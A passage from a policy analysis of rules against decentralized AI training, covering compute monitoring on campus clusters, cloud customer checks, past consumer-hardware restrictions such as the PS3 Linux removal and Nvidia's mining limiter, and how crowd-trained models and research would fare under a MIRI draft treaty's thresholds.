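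Declarations would be the easiest requirement to meet, because campus clusters run Slurm or similar software, which queues jobs and records who submitted each one, when it ran and how many GPUs it reserved. The GPU queues on Indiana's Carbonate cluster handled 156,439 jobs in 2022, or about 430 a day. Slurm does not record what a program does, though, and a job name such as "test3" doesn't reveal it. Indiana also uses a tool that records which applications run, which allowed Weakley and colleagues to separate deep learning from traditional simulation.

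Running jobs again is expensive if inspectors choose them at random. Suppose 10 of 100,000 jobs are prohibited and inspectors repeat 1 percent of all jobs. Their chance of picking at least one prohibited job is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent

For a 90 percent chance, they would have to repeat about 21 percent of the jobs, which would take roughly a fifth of the cluster's capacity. Concentrating on the largest jobs would be much more efficient.

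The draft also allows the technical body to limit hardware. Slower links between chips would hinder AI training more than the use of finished models, but they would also slow simulations that spread one problem over many computers. Each computer in Polaris has two 200-gigabit connections for such work. A cluster restricted to high-precision arithmetic could still serve many physicists, because many physical simulations need 64-bit numbers, but it would be of little use to AI researchers, because AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. On a shared campus machine, either restriction would burden some users for the sake of monitoring others.

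Separate clusters would make these limits easier to apply. Under the draft, governments should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, and checks can be lighter where AI use is unlikely. But TX-Gaia, like many academic machines, combines GPU computers with others that have only ordinary processors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that separating the two types may cause more trouble than it saves.

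### Software that recognizes training

Universities already collect much of the data that automatic checks would need. Purdue University's computing center, RCAC, records the power, memory and utilization of every GPU every 10 seconds to find users who leave reserved GPUs idle, according to its *GPU Usage Monitoring*. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) uses readings taken every second on a large academic cluster. Users in that study could opt out of having their job data captured. A compulsory check could not allow this, because anyone with something to hide would opt out.

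The readings are difficult to interpret. The MIT challenge used 3,430 TX-Gaia jobs that Tang and colleagues had labeled by hand. Software had to classify each job as one of 26 types of neural network from 60 seconds of GPU readings. The best accuracy was 93 percent with readings from the middle of a job and 83 percent with readings from the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading data. Every labeled job was a neural network, so the challenge didn't test how often software would mistake a climate model for AI training. The same limitation may apply to the 95 percent accuracy that Ansari cites for recognizing training, which comes from work with datasets such as this one.

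Rahman and Tajdari tested the more relevant distinction, between training and all other work. They ran 162 programs, including scientific calculations, graphics rendering and the use of finished AI models, on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier uses nine measurements a second, such as power and temperature, and has no access to the user's code or data. It separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the other work and missing about 1 percent of the training. It was less accurate on some unfamiliar kinds of disguised training.

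A campus cluster would be a harder test because a physics department could run more different non-AI programs in one semester than the experiments included. No experiment used more than one server, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that real data centers run a wider variety of programs. Only 185 of the 1,404 runs were neither training nor the use of an AI model, and 34 of those were idle GPUs.

Measurements from outside the chip are harder for an operator to falsify. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, use of AI models and other work with 97 percent accuracy. They tested only that GPU, so nobody knows yet how well the method works on other chips. The probe also requires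 physical access and, in their view, probably continuous on-site supervision.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different kind of monitor on the same type of chip, one that learns the pattern of the declared work and raises an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recordings with prohibited training and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If all 256 GPUs of Big Red 200 produced false alarms at that rate, there would be about 700 a day, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm.

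This method suits a company that runs the same chatbot all day. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the GPU was idle. A university adds new programs every week, and each could trigger the same alarm. Legal training is a bigger obstacle, because if the reference recordings include training, the monitor treats it as normal and can miss hidden training. A university where students train small models every day would have to include training in the recordings, because it is part of the university's declared work.

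### Why most alarms would be false

As with phone traffic, even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms, because prohibited jobs are rare. Take a cluster with 100,000 jobs a year, of which 10 are prohibited, and a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time for both kinds:

- It flags 99 percent of the 10 prohibited jobs, or about 10.
- It also flags 1 percent of the 99,990 permitted jobs, or about 1,000.

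Only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. If a staff member spent an hour on each alarm, checking them all would take roughly half a year of full-time work. Each false alarm also requires somebody to explain unpublished research to an inspector.

The number of alarms depends heavily on which jobs the university checks in the first place:

| Jobs checked | Error rate for permitted jobs | False alarms |
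|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| All 100,000 | 3.06%, as in Rahman and Tajdari's test | 3,060 |
| The 47,000 that used a GPU | 1% | 470 |
| The 200 largest | 1% | 2 |

The second row is only a rough guide, because Rahman and Tajdari classified half-minute readings rather than whole jobs. The third row uses a finding from Indiana, where 53 percent of the 295,470 jobs that reserved GPUs between July 2020 and March 2023 never used them. Weakley and colleagues attribute this partly to new users learning the system. The fourth row assumes that all 10 prohibited jobs are among the 200 largest.

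Even these figures are too favorable, because they assume a classifier that recognizes *prohibited* work, while the published classifiers recognize training, most of which is legal. On a deep learning cluster, a perfectly accurate training classifier could still flag thousands of students. Under the MIRI draft, whether a run must be reported depends on its size.

Size is much easier to check. An A100 running at its full 16-bit speed needs about 8,900 hours to perform 10²² FLOP, the draft's reporting threshold, so a project that has used fewer A100-hours cannot have reached the threshold with 16-bit arithmetic, whatever it was running. A researcher with four A100s would need at least three months of uninterrupted use. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, the level of the ban, would occupy all the GPUs of Big Red 200 for at least 145 days, and other users would notice. Real jobs are far less efficient. At Indiana,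 average GPU utilization per job was only 11 percent, or 26 percent excluding jobs that never used a GPU.

A university could therefore add up each project's GPU-hours from its Slurm records and examine only the few projects that come close to the threshold. The totals need to be per project because a long training run can consist of many short jobs. The main weakness is that this check could miss a run spread over several institutions, since each sees only its own part. But if each cluster contributed less than 10²² FLOP, a run at the ban level would need more than a hundred clusters. Inspectors could also give priority to jobs that regularly exchange data with machines outside the university.

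### Identity checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies could make the same count for their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024, quoted by Rahman and Tajdari) proposes that computing providers act as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules. As part of this, providers would run "know your customer" checks, as banks do, to find out who owns and runs an organization that wants to rent a large number of chips, and what it wants them for. Ansari describes a version in which the provider counts each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at data or code.

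The 2023 executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers, but it is no longer in force. The US licensing rule of November 2026 gives data-center operators a narrower reason to check, because they need to know where a customer that uses a lot of computing power has its headquarters. Ansari considers identity checks technically straightforward for one provider. They still leave a gap, because no provider can see what a customer rents from others.

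Few academics have a cloud budget, so few would encounter these checks as customers. Universities could be affected more as hosts. A regional cluster that serves researchers from dozens of institutions does much the same job as a cloud company, and a broad definition of "provider" would cover it. Its operators already know users through their university accounts, so confirming names would take little work, but tracing who funds every visiting researcher and company partner would take more. Neither Rahman nor Scher and colleagues estimate what registration or monitoring would cost a university.

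### Moving small clusters into shared facilities

Under the MIRI draft, large data centers could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into one, and their owners would use them remotely. Polaris would probably stay at Argonne, while a department with one B200 server might have to move it to a large data center.

The change would hardly matter to many researchers, because they already send jobs to a campus cluster from a laptop and never see the machine. German institutions without their own cluster have to use one elsewhere or do without. A professional center may also provide better cooling, backup and security than a converted storeroom, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

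Other work needs the machine nearby. A robotics laboratory may need an answer within milliseconds, a microscope can produce more data than the building's internet connection can carry, and researchers who study computer hardware need to open it. The draft adds obstacles for them even after the move. The technical body has to approve the transfer of any chip, so a student could not simply swap a faulty GPU for a spare from the next room. A broken chip also counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

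Control over the queue also matters, since the workshop report found that shared campus clusters often cause significant delays. Of the 87 academic clusters in Germany, twelve require outside users to submit a proposal that passes peer review, while nine require only a simple request. Ten serve particular research groups exclusively, and those groups would lose the most if their hardware were pooled. The draft does not require pooling and lets owners keep access to their chips, but it sets no rules on priority, opening hours or fees.

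Institutions with little hardware have the most reason to want such rules. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at the US universities with the most research activity made up about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A small college that sent its only server to a shared center would join a system that larger universities already know how to use. Scher and colleagues mention that the US government could take private chips through eminent domain if it paid compensation. Payment for the server would not cover the technician, the travel or the months of waiting, so a fair scheme would also have to guarantee the college at least as many GPU-hours as it had before.

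## Consumer hardware limits: PlayStation 3, Nvidia's mining limiter and the RTX 4090

Nobody has yet restricted consumer hardware to stop decentralized AI training. But manufacturers and the US government have restricted game consoles and gaming cards for other reasons, and researchers used both as cheap computers. Four of these cases give some idea of who else such a limit affects.

| Year | Restriction | Decided by | Target | What it limited |
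|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | End of Linux on the PlayStation 3 | Sony | "Security concerns" | A feature of the console |
| 2017 | No gaming-card drivers in data centers | Nvidia | Companies that used gaming cards instead of data-center cards | A use, by contract |
| 2021 | Slower Ethereum mining on new gaming cards | Nvidia | Cryptocurrency miners | A workload, recognized on the card |
| 2023 | License requirement for exporting the RTX 4090 to China | US Commerce Department | Chinese AI development | A product, by its speed |

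### Research clusters built from consoles

The first PlayStation 3 models let owners install a second operating system, usually Linux, and run their own programs. Sony sold the console cheaply and expected to earn the money back on games, so laboratories could get computing hardware at a low price without buying any games. Several groups connected consoles into small supercomputers.

Sony ended this with a software update on April 1, 2010. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) gave "security concerns" as the reason without describing them. Owners who refused the update kept Linux but lost online play and could not use new games and films that required the new software. Sony had already left Linux support out of the slimmer model it launched in September 2009, so a laboratory that wanted more consoles had to find old ones.

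The US Air Force had the best-known cluster. Milian (2010), in *Is the Air Force's Playstation 3 supercomputer program on its last life?*, reported that the Air Force had started with 336 consoles and ordered another 1,700. The update did not affect these consoles immediately, since they never went online to play, but replacements were a problem. According to Engadget's *Air Force feels afterburned as Sony clips the PS3's Linux wings* (2010), the Air Force's research laboratory said that Sony installed the latest software even on refurbished consoles. A console sent for repair could therefore come back without Linux.

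The project went ahead anyway. *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010) announced a December 1 opening, eight months after the update. The machine combined 1,760 console processors with 168 graphics processors and ran at 500 TFLOP/s. It cost about $2 million, which the laboratory estimated was a tenth to a twentieth of the price of equivalent equipment.

A smaller academic cluster even grew after the update. The physicist Gaurav Khanna started it with 16 consoles at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth to simulate black holes. The project's page at the University of Rhode Island notes that the console stopped being an open platform in March 2010, but it also describes a cluster of more than 400 consoles, some donated by Sony and the Air Force. Seven of the 15 publications it lists date from 2011 or later. In 2014 the Air Force transferred 176 of its consoles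 to the project (Khanna and Volkema, 2014, *CRADA Report*). UMass Dartmouth's *PS3 supercomputer leads in cryptography contest* (2014) reported that the 176-console machine was leading an international competition.

By then better hardware was available. Khanna and Volkema rated a console at 150 billion operations per second. They had also tested a $5,000 PC with three dual-processor gaming cards and rated it at about 35 trillion, equal to about 230 consoles. An article quoted by OSNews likewise says that console clusters lasted only a few years before technology advanced.

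The documents are good evidence that Sony's update didn't shut down these two clusters. They are weaker evidence of its total effect, because a laboratory that dropped its plans in 2010 had no results to publish. Both groups also had advantages that a typical department lacks. The Air Force had bought its consoles in bulk, and Khanna received donations from Sony.

Household owners eventually got some compensation. The first of several lawsuits began in April 2010. In June 2018, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $3.75 million fund in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, of which $1.25 million went to lawyers' fees and costs. Sony denied any wrongdoing. The settlement covered only people who had bought a console for family, personal or household use, so a university that had bought a hundred for research could not claim.

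### Why Folding@home left the console

Folding@home also ran on the PlayStation 3, but it did not need Linux. Sony distributed it as an ordinary application, and it continued for two and a half years after the update that removed Linux support.

Folding@home on the PlayStation 3 ended in November 2012. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 System Software Update (v4.30)* (2012) announced that, after discussions with Stanford University, which then ran the project, Sony had decided to retire the application that contained Folding@home. Folding@home's *Folding on the Sony Playstation 3 (PS3)* attributes the decision to discussions with Sony. Neither gives a reason. In *Why was the PS3 client discontinued?*, a thread on the project's forum, one participant suggests that Sony needed the storage space but then finds no statement to support this. Others say that the console was no longer productive. That fits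 with Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Removed from PS3 with 4.30 Update*, which placed the console well behind the graphics processors of the day.

More than 15 million console owners had taken part and donated over 100 million hours, or about seven hours each. The loss in 2012 was probably small because PCs had become much faster, and the Linux restriction did not cause it. Sony's withdrawal of the application still shows how much a volunteer project on a closed device depends on the manufacturer, because owners who wanted to continue had no approved way to do so.

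### Nvidia's ban on gaming cards in data centers

In late 2017 Nvidia changed the license for its GeForce and Titan drivers, the software that lets a computer use those graphics cards. Under the new license, the drivers were "not licensed for datacenter deployment". Buyers could still put the cards they owned anywhere, but they needed Nvidia's driver to run them at full speed.

The clause mattered because consumer cards were much cheaper. According to The Register's *Nvidia* (2018), a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost $699, while a Tesla V100, the data-center card, cost more than $9,000. The V100 was much faster, especially in high-precision arithmetic, but many research programs did not need that precision. A technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that the clause could expose researchers to legal threats for using the cheaper cards.

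Nvidia replied that it wanted to prevent misuse in "demanding, large-scale enterprise environments" and did not intend to prohibit research below data-center scale. A spokesperson also said that most academic projects were too small to count as data centers (Fortune, 2018). The license did not define "data center." *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of the GPU company Lambda, guessed that a small rack in an office would be allowed and a warehouse full of servers would not. A campus cluster falls between the two. Nvidia told The Register that data centers are typically larger installations, often with several servers in a rack, that give many users constant access to GPUs, a description that fits many university machine rooms.

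The one well-documented case of enforcement concerned a company, the large Japanese hosting provider Sakura Internet, which rented out servers with Titan X cards. In a notice of December 21, 2017, which TechPowerUp published in machine translation, Sakura told customers that Nvidia considered downloading the new driver onto these servers to be copyright infringement. Sakura temporarily stopped accepting new orders for them while it consulted experts, but continued to rent out servers with Tesla cards. The notice dates the license change to November 30. The Register found a copy of the license dated a month later that lacked the clause, so Nvidia may not have updated all its pages at once.

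No lawsuit against a university became public. The effect on research seems to have been modest, since American laboratories still listed gaming cards among their shared GPUs in 2024. But nobody counted the universities that bought more expensive cards to be safe, or the server makers that stopped offering cheaper machines. Large institutions with legal departments may well have obeyed the clause more strictly than small laboratories did.

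The promise to researchers never became part of the license. The February 2025 version still excludes data centers and has no exception for research. The original text, which Nvidia kept on its Singapore site, made one exception for data centers, allowing blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. The 2025 version dropped that exception. Manufacturers choose exceptions to suit their business, and hospitals and universities have no say in them.

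### A limiter for Ethereum mining

In 2021 Nvidia began limiting cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards because miners were buying cards that gamers could not find in shops. Miners earned cryptocurrency by running the same calculation over and over. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect the algorithm used to mine Ethereum, then the most popular currency for GPU mining, and cut mining speed by about half. In May the company extended the limit to newly made versions of several faster cards. It also sold separate processors for miners.

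The limiter is the closest precedent for a device that recognizes and slows AI training. It worked roughly as follows:

1. While a program ran, the driver looked for characteristic features of the Ethereum algorithm.
2. If it found them, it reduced the speed of that calculation.
3. The driver, the chip and the card's built-in software checked one another, so that owners could not simply remove the limit.

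Nvidia said that games and other programs would run normally. There were no widely reported cases of the limiter slowing scientific software. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Nvidia did not publish an error rate, and a researcher whose program ran slightly slower than expected might not have suspected the graphics card. Nvidia also avoided Sony's mistake of taking a feature away from existing customers, because it applied the limit to new cards and labeled them.

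Outside programmers partly bypassed the limiter within months and fully bypassed it by May 2022. A few months later, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so the limiter lost its purpose. It is hard to judge whether the limiter helped gamers in the meantime, because cards remained scarce and expensive throughout 2021 and prices fell in 2022 along with the value of cryptocurrencies.

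### The RTX 4090 and the Chinese market

Companies imposed the first three restrictions, but in October 2023 the US Commerce Department brought a gaming card, the RTX 4090, under its export controls on AI chips. Exporters would need a license to send China any chip with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, even if the manufacturer sold it for games. Data-center chips could need one at a much lower TPP. Exporters could use a simplified notification procedure for consumer chips above the 4,800 threshold, but Nvidia designed a slower card instead.

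The RTX 4090, the fastest gaming card of its generation, performs about 330 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which gives it a TPP of 330 × 16, or about 5,280. Nvidia took it off the Chinese market and in December 2023 introduced the RTX 4090 D, which has 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,710. The official price stayed at 12,999 yuan, so Chinese gamers, animators and university laboratories paid the same for about a tenth less computing power.

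For the next generation Nvidia made a more selective cut. The RTX 5090 D, introduced in January 2025, had as many general processing cores as the unrestricted RTX 5090 and the same amount of memory. The company reduced only the speed of AI calculations:

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Chips needed to exceed the MIRI draft's cluster limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 24 | 48 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,710 | 24 | 54 |
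| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 32 | 38 |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 32 | 54 |
| H100 (data center) | 15,840 | 80 | 17 |

A limit on AI arithmetic would have little effect on projects like Folding@home, because protein simulations rely mainly on the general cores. It would do more harm to a hospital that trains imaging models on gaming cards, because that legitimate work uses the units that Nvidia slowed down.

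The public specifications leave little doubt about what buyers of the slower cards lost, but the evidence on prices is weaker. In the weeks before the rule took effect, Chinese shops raised the price of the original 4090 far above the official level. By the end of 2023, it often cost more than $2,000 in the United States, against a list price of $1,599. Chinese companies were stockpiling the card, and workshops were rebuilding gaming models for use in AI servers. But demand for AI hardware was rising worldwide in the same months, so the rule cannot explain the whole increase. Nobody appears to have measured how many Chinese laboratories had to change their plans.

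The limit on gaming cards appears to still be in force in December 2026. The US has revised its chip rules several times since 2023, but the latest change, the November license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies, does not lift the limit on the 4090.

### Limiting a product, a use or a workload

Export officials could block the RTX 4090 based on its speed, without knowing how anyone would use it. That is the main advantage of limiting a product, but it also burdens people outside AI, since a film student loses access to the same card as an AI company. The manufacturer can reduce this burden by designing a new product just below the limit, as Nvidia did twice. Everyone then gets a slightly slower card, and gaming cards can still be used for some AI training.

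Nvidia's license banned the use of its gaming cards in data centers. This didn't affect gamers or home researchers, and Nvidia could choose not to enforce the ban against a small laboratory. But such a clause works only against violators who can be found. Sakura was easy to find because it advertised its servers on the open market. A group that trains a model on gaming cards in private homes has no data center to inspect and no customers to warn, and it wouldn't be violating the data center ban. Legislators could prohibit contributing a card to a banned training run, but they would still need a way to discover the run.

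A limiter that detects one kind of workload on the card and slows only that should burden other users the least, because everything else can run at full speed. Ethereum mining was unusually easy to target because every miner ran the same published algorithm and could not change it without leaving the currency. AI training has no single algorithm like that. It consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and so do image enhancement in games, photo editing and some scientific programs. In experiments, classifiers can separate training from other work fairly well, but only when nobody has much opportunity to disguise it.

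Even a perfect detector on a gaming card could not measure a training run's total FLOP, because each card processes only its own share. At its full rated speed, an RTX 4090 would need almost a year to reach the MIRI draft's reporting threshold and nearly a century to reach the level it bans, so any prohibited run on gaming cards must involve many of them. The detector might be unable to distinguish one card's share of such a run from a student's homework or a hospital's share of a federated project.

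A limiter would have to slow all training or let all of it through, unless each card also reported its activity to someone who could add up the work done across many cards. Slowing all training would end a lot of harmless work on home computers. Reporting would spare that work, but it would make the graphics card a monitoring device in a private home. Nvidia's limiter did neither, because the company objected to mining on its gaming cards at any scale.

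### Would households notice?

Supporters of strict limits reply that the limits don't need to cover household devices. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the most advanced AI chips are specialized products, so governments could track them with few side effects. An H100 cost around $30,000 in 2025 and needs data-center power and cooling. The supplement says these chips are tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than the ordinary processors in home computers.

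The argument is convincing for most households. Hardly anyone owns an H100, and exceeding the draft's limit would take 48 RTX 4090s in one building, far more than a family with three gaming PCs has. Counting only chips with high-bandwidth memory would reduce the effect on homes further.

Consumer graphics cards are closer to data-center chips than ordinary processors are. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), an H100 is three times as fast as an RTX 4090 and 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090. The differences in memory and in the speed of connections between chips are larger, which is why companies still prefer data-center chips. Low-communication training does not remove the memory limit, but the top gaming card's memory rose from 24 to 32 gigabytes in one generation.

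Some companies are already interested in this unused capacity. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a system that could reward PC owners for lending idle graphics cards to AI developers. The patent does not mean Microsoft will build the system, and the company has not set out a payment scheme. If such services became common, regulators could no longer assume that gaming cards are unrelated to AI training.

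Supporters can argue more narrowly that restricting the very best gaming cards would be tolerable as long as ordinary laptops stayed unrestricted. The Chinese market gives some support for this, since the slower cards still ran games well and most buyers had never been able to afford a 4090. Such a restriction would most affect people who do serious work on a small budget, such as a university group that chose gaming cards because it could not afford an H100.

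How long the burden would stay this small depends on the threshold. The Air Force's 500 TFLOP/s system filled a machine room in 2010, but about six RTX 4090s have the same rated speed at 32-bit precision. Cheaper gaming cards still might not reach a fixed limit soon. Nvidia's second-fastest gaming card had a TPP of about 3,120 in the 4090's generation and 3,600 in the next. At that rate of growth, it would take roughly two more generations to reach the American limit of 4,800.

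## Open-source and crowd-trained AI models under research and release rules

Phone makers, hospitals and Folding@home are not the intended targets of the rules against decentralized AI training, but some open-source AI developers are. Most open-source developers adapt existing models on a few GPUs. Others train new language models over the internet on other people's hardware, which the countermeasures are designed to detect or prevent. The burden on those projects is mostly intended, except when a rule also covers very small models, ordinary research or software that hospitals use.

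### Three crowd-trained models

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Crowd-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | March 2026 | 2026 |
| Contributors | 30, by arrangement | At least 70, open to anyone | Open to volunteers |
| Hardware | Up to 112 H100s in data centers | Servers with eight or more B200s | Home computers |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 658 million |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | About 13 billion (assumed) |
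| Training compute (6ND) | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | About 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| MMLU score | 32.7% | 67.1% | None, untrained at release |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), companies and individuals provided servers with eight H100 GPUs each, in up to eight data centers on three continents. The run began with four servers and grew to 14. Communication took 17 percent of the time when the servers were spread around the world and about 4 percent when all were in the United States. The model scored below Meta's smaller LLaMA-2-7B, which had trained on twice as much text and reached 41.7 percent on MMLU.

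*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes Prime Intellect's next model, which has 32 billion parameters and which anyone could help train. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developers reward good answers. This method suits scattered machines because they can work at different times. It is unclear whether this training improved the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to decentralization.

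Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report the largest of these runs. Anyone with a suitable server could join without asking, so the company Covenant AI needed a way to reject useless or dishonest work. Each round went as follows:

1. Participants trained their own copies for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and compressed the changes more than 146-fold.
2. They uploaded the changes to cloud storage.
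3. A program called the validator tested a sample of these uploads to see whether each one reduced the model's errors. It penalized participants whose changes helped more on random data than on the data assigned to them, a sign of copying.
4. The validator selected up to 20 contributions. Everyone downloaded these and averaged them.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, and the validator accepted 16.9. Bittensor, a blockchain network, coordinated and rewarded the participants. The finished model slightly outscored LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU (67.1 versus 65.6 percent) with a little over half the training compute, but did worse on several other tests. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in 2023, so the largest crowd-trained model was comparable to one released nearly three years earlier.

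CrowdGPT aims to have volunteers train a much smaller model. Its model card, *Crowd-v1*, describes random starting weights that "contain no useful language knowledge". The card gives the model's size as both 502 million and 658 million parameters, but the dimensions it lists match the larger figure. The 13 billion tokens in the table are an assumption based on the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

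### Who could have stopped them

Prime Intellect could have stopped the training of INTELLECT-1. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people could contribute only through the company's platform, where an H100 server cost around $20 an hour. Every server also had to send a signal to a central record every two seconds, and the system removed any server that sent none for six seconds. When four of 12 servers failed at once, the team decided to return to a saved copy of the model.

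Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run, but it was still partly centralized. A validator determined whose work counted, the developers changed the training settings during the run, and participants all stored their uploads with Cloudflare. Covenant AI could therefore have ended the run by switching off the validator, and a court could probably have disrupted it through Cloudflare. But each participant had a complete copy of the model, so a determined group could have continued with a new validator and different storage.

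CrowdGPT supplies volunteers with the starting weights and software, so its organizers are the obvious people to contact. The model card does not state whether they could stop training once it had started.

### What each threshold would demand

| Threshold | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Crowd-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: report and approval (MIRI draft) | Above | Above | Below |
| 10²³ FLOP: sign of a general-purpose model (EU) | Below | Above | Below |
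| 10²⁴ FLOP: ban (MIRI draft) | Below | Below, at 48% | Below |
| 10²⁵ FLOP: presumption of systemic risk (EU) | Below | Below, at 5% | Below |

Under a threshold of 10²² FLOP, Prime Intellect and Covenant AI would have to submit their code and data and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Disclosure would be much easier for them than for a hospital. Prime Intellect had already published its code, training data and intermediate versions of the model without being required to. On-site approval would be harder, because Covenant's participants came and went during training and the developers did not know in advance who would take part.

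The EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP would probably subject Covenant AI to documentation and copyright duties, though the open-source exemption would remove some of them. INTELLECT-1's training compute was 40 percent below the threshold.

The MIRI draft would ban a training run at **10²⁴ FLOP**. Covenant-72B would have reached that threshold with 2.3 trillion training tokens, not much more than Meta used for LLaMA-2, instead of 1.1 trillion. The EU would require risk evaluations and incident reports at **10²⁵ FLOP**, 21 times as much computation as Covenant AI used.

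Crowd-v1 would have to train on 2.5 trillion tokens to reach even the lowest threshold. Its volunteers could still break the draft's cluster rule, even though the training itself would be legal, because 48 RTX 4090s working together exceed the hardware limit. Covenant's participants would have a more basic problem, because a single server with eight B200s exceeds the limit.

Similar amounts of computation can produce very different models. Lidin and colleagues also tested a model from Psyche Consilience, another project that trains over the internet. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, its training used 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of Covenant's total, yet it scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing. The MIRI draft would require the same approval for both models.

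The training thresholds would have little effect on developers who only adapt open models. Covenant AI turned its model into a chatbot by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens, which took about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. An outside group could do the same without reporting it. The draft's research rules, however, have no minimum compute threshold.

### Article VIII and the research behind these models

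Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would materially advance artificial superintelligence (ASI) or undermine the checks on compliance. One category covers distributed or decentralized training methods "that would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities", as well as methods designed to evade the training thresholds. Other categories cover better ways to train general-purpose models, alternatives to machine learning, and faster AI chips.

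Training methods for consumer hardware are not a separate category, but Scher and colleagues' notes give research into consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently as an example of one the technical body might add later. The CrowdGPT research could already fall under the decentralized-training category, but a regulator would have to explain how a method for a 658-million-parameter model would enable superintelligence.

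The technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if they made it available for review. Governments would have to prevent banned work, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Researchers could ask the body's research division where a project stood, but the article sets no deadline for an answer. Article IX would add penalties, interviews and possibly monitoring of where former researchers live and work.

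### Which papers and libraries it would reach

New work on SparseLoCo, the method used to train Covenant-72B, would almost certainly be restricted because the method is designed to train large language models on scattered hardware with as little communication as possible. The same applies to the software Prime Intellect wrote for its two models.

It is less clear how the rules would apply to federated learning. DiLoCo belongs to the FedOpt family, so a better optimizer for hospitals might also improve language-model training. The rules' wording covers a method based on what it would enable, regardless of what its inventor intended.

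A regulator could restrict secure aggregation for a different reason, arguing that improvements to it undermine verification because it hides individual updates from inspectors too.

Article VIII's permission for medical research should protect papers that only apply an existing federated method to patient data, such as those on the brain-tumor and COVID-19 projects, but papers that improve the method would be at risk.

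Open libraries often serve several purposes at once:

- BigScience's *Petals* lets people run models of up to 405 billion parameters by splitting them across volunteers' graphics cards. Running a finished model is not training, but Petals also supports fine-tuning, so better fine-tuning could be restricted.
- Flower is a widely used open-source library for federated learning, including in medicine. Kryś and colleagues list the company behind it, Flower Labs, among the most prominent startups in decentralized training.
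- Gloo is a general communication library that Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-1. It was built for ordinary clusters and has many unrelated users, so restricting it would make little sense.

The ban on sharing could extend to work that introduces no new methods. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) surveys decentralized training and compares INTELLECT-1 with Meta's Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s. If the technical body banned the underlying methods, teaching from the survey or publishing a new edition could be an offense. The draft does not settle what should happen to papers and code already online.

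Even research that helps regulators could need clearance. Rahman published a simulator that calculates how much training a developer could do on hardware below the registration limits. It is meant to help governments close that gap, but Article VIII has no explicit exception for such work. Rahman also relied on open publication by the people he wants to regulate. He first assumed that developers could compress their updates 16-fold, then raised this to 150-fold after Covenant AI published its results. Without those results, he would have underestimated what such networks could do.

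Exempting small experiments from research restrictions would spare many academics, but it would also defeat the purpose of the restrictions, because researchers usually test new methods on small models first. The main DiLoCo experiment used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so an exemption for experiments below 10²² FLOP would have covered the paper that made later crowd-trained models possible.

American encryption policy is a closer precedent for restricting code. As Scher and colleagues note, the US treated encryption as a military export until 1996. In 1995, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the government for the right to publish encryption code he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favor on free-speech grounds in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The dispute never settled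 whether the US can restrict the publication of software in this way. Article VIII would raise the question again for AI code.

### Why the draft restricts research at all

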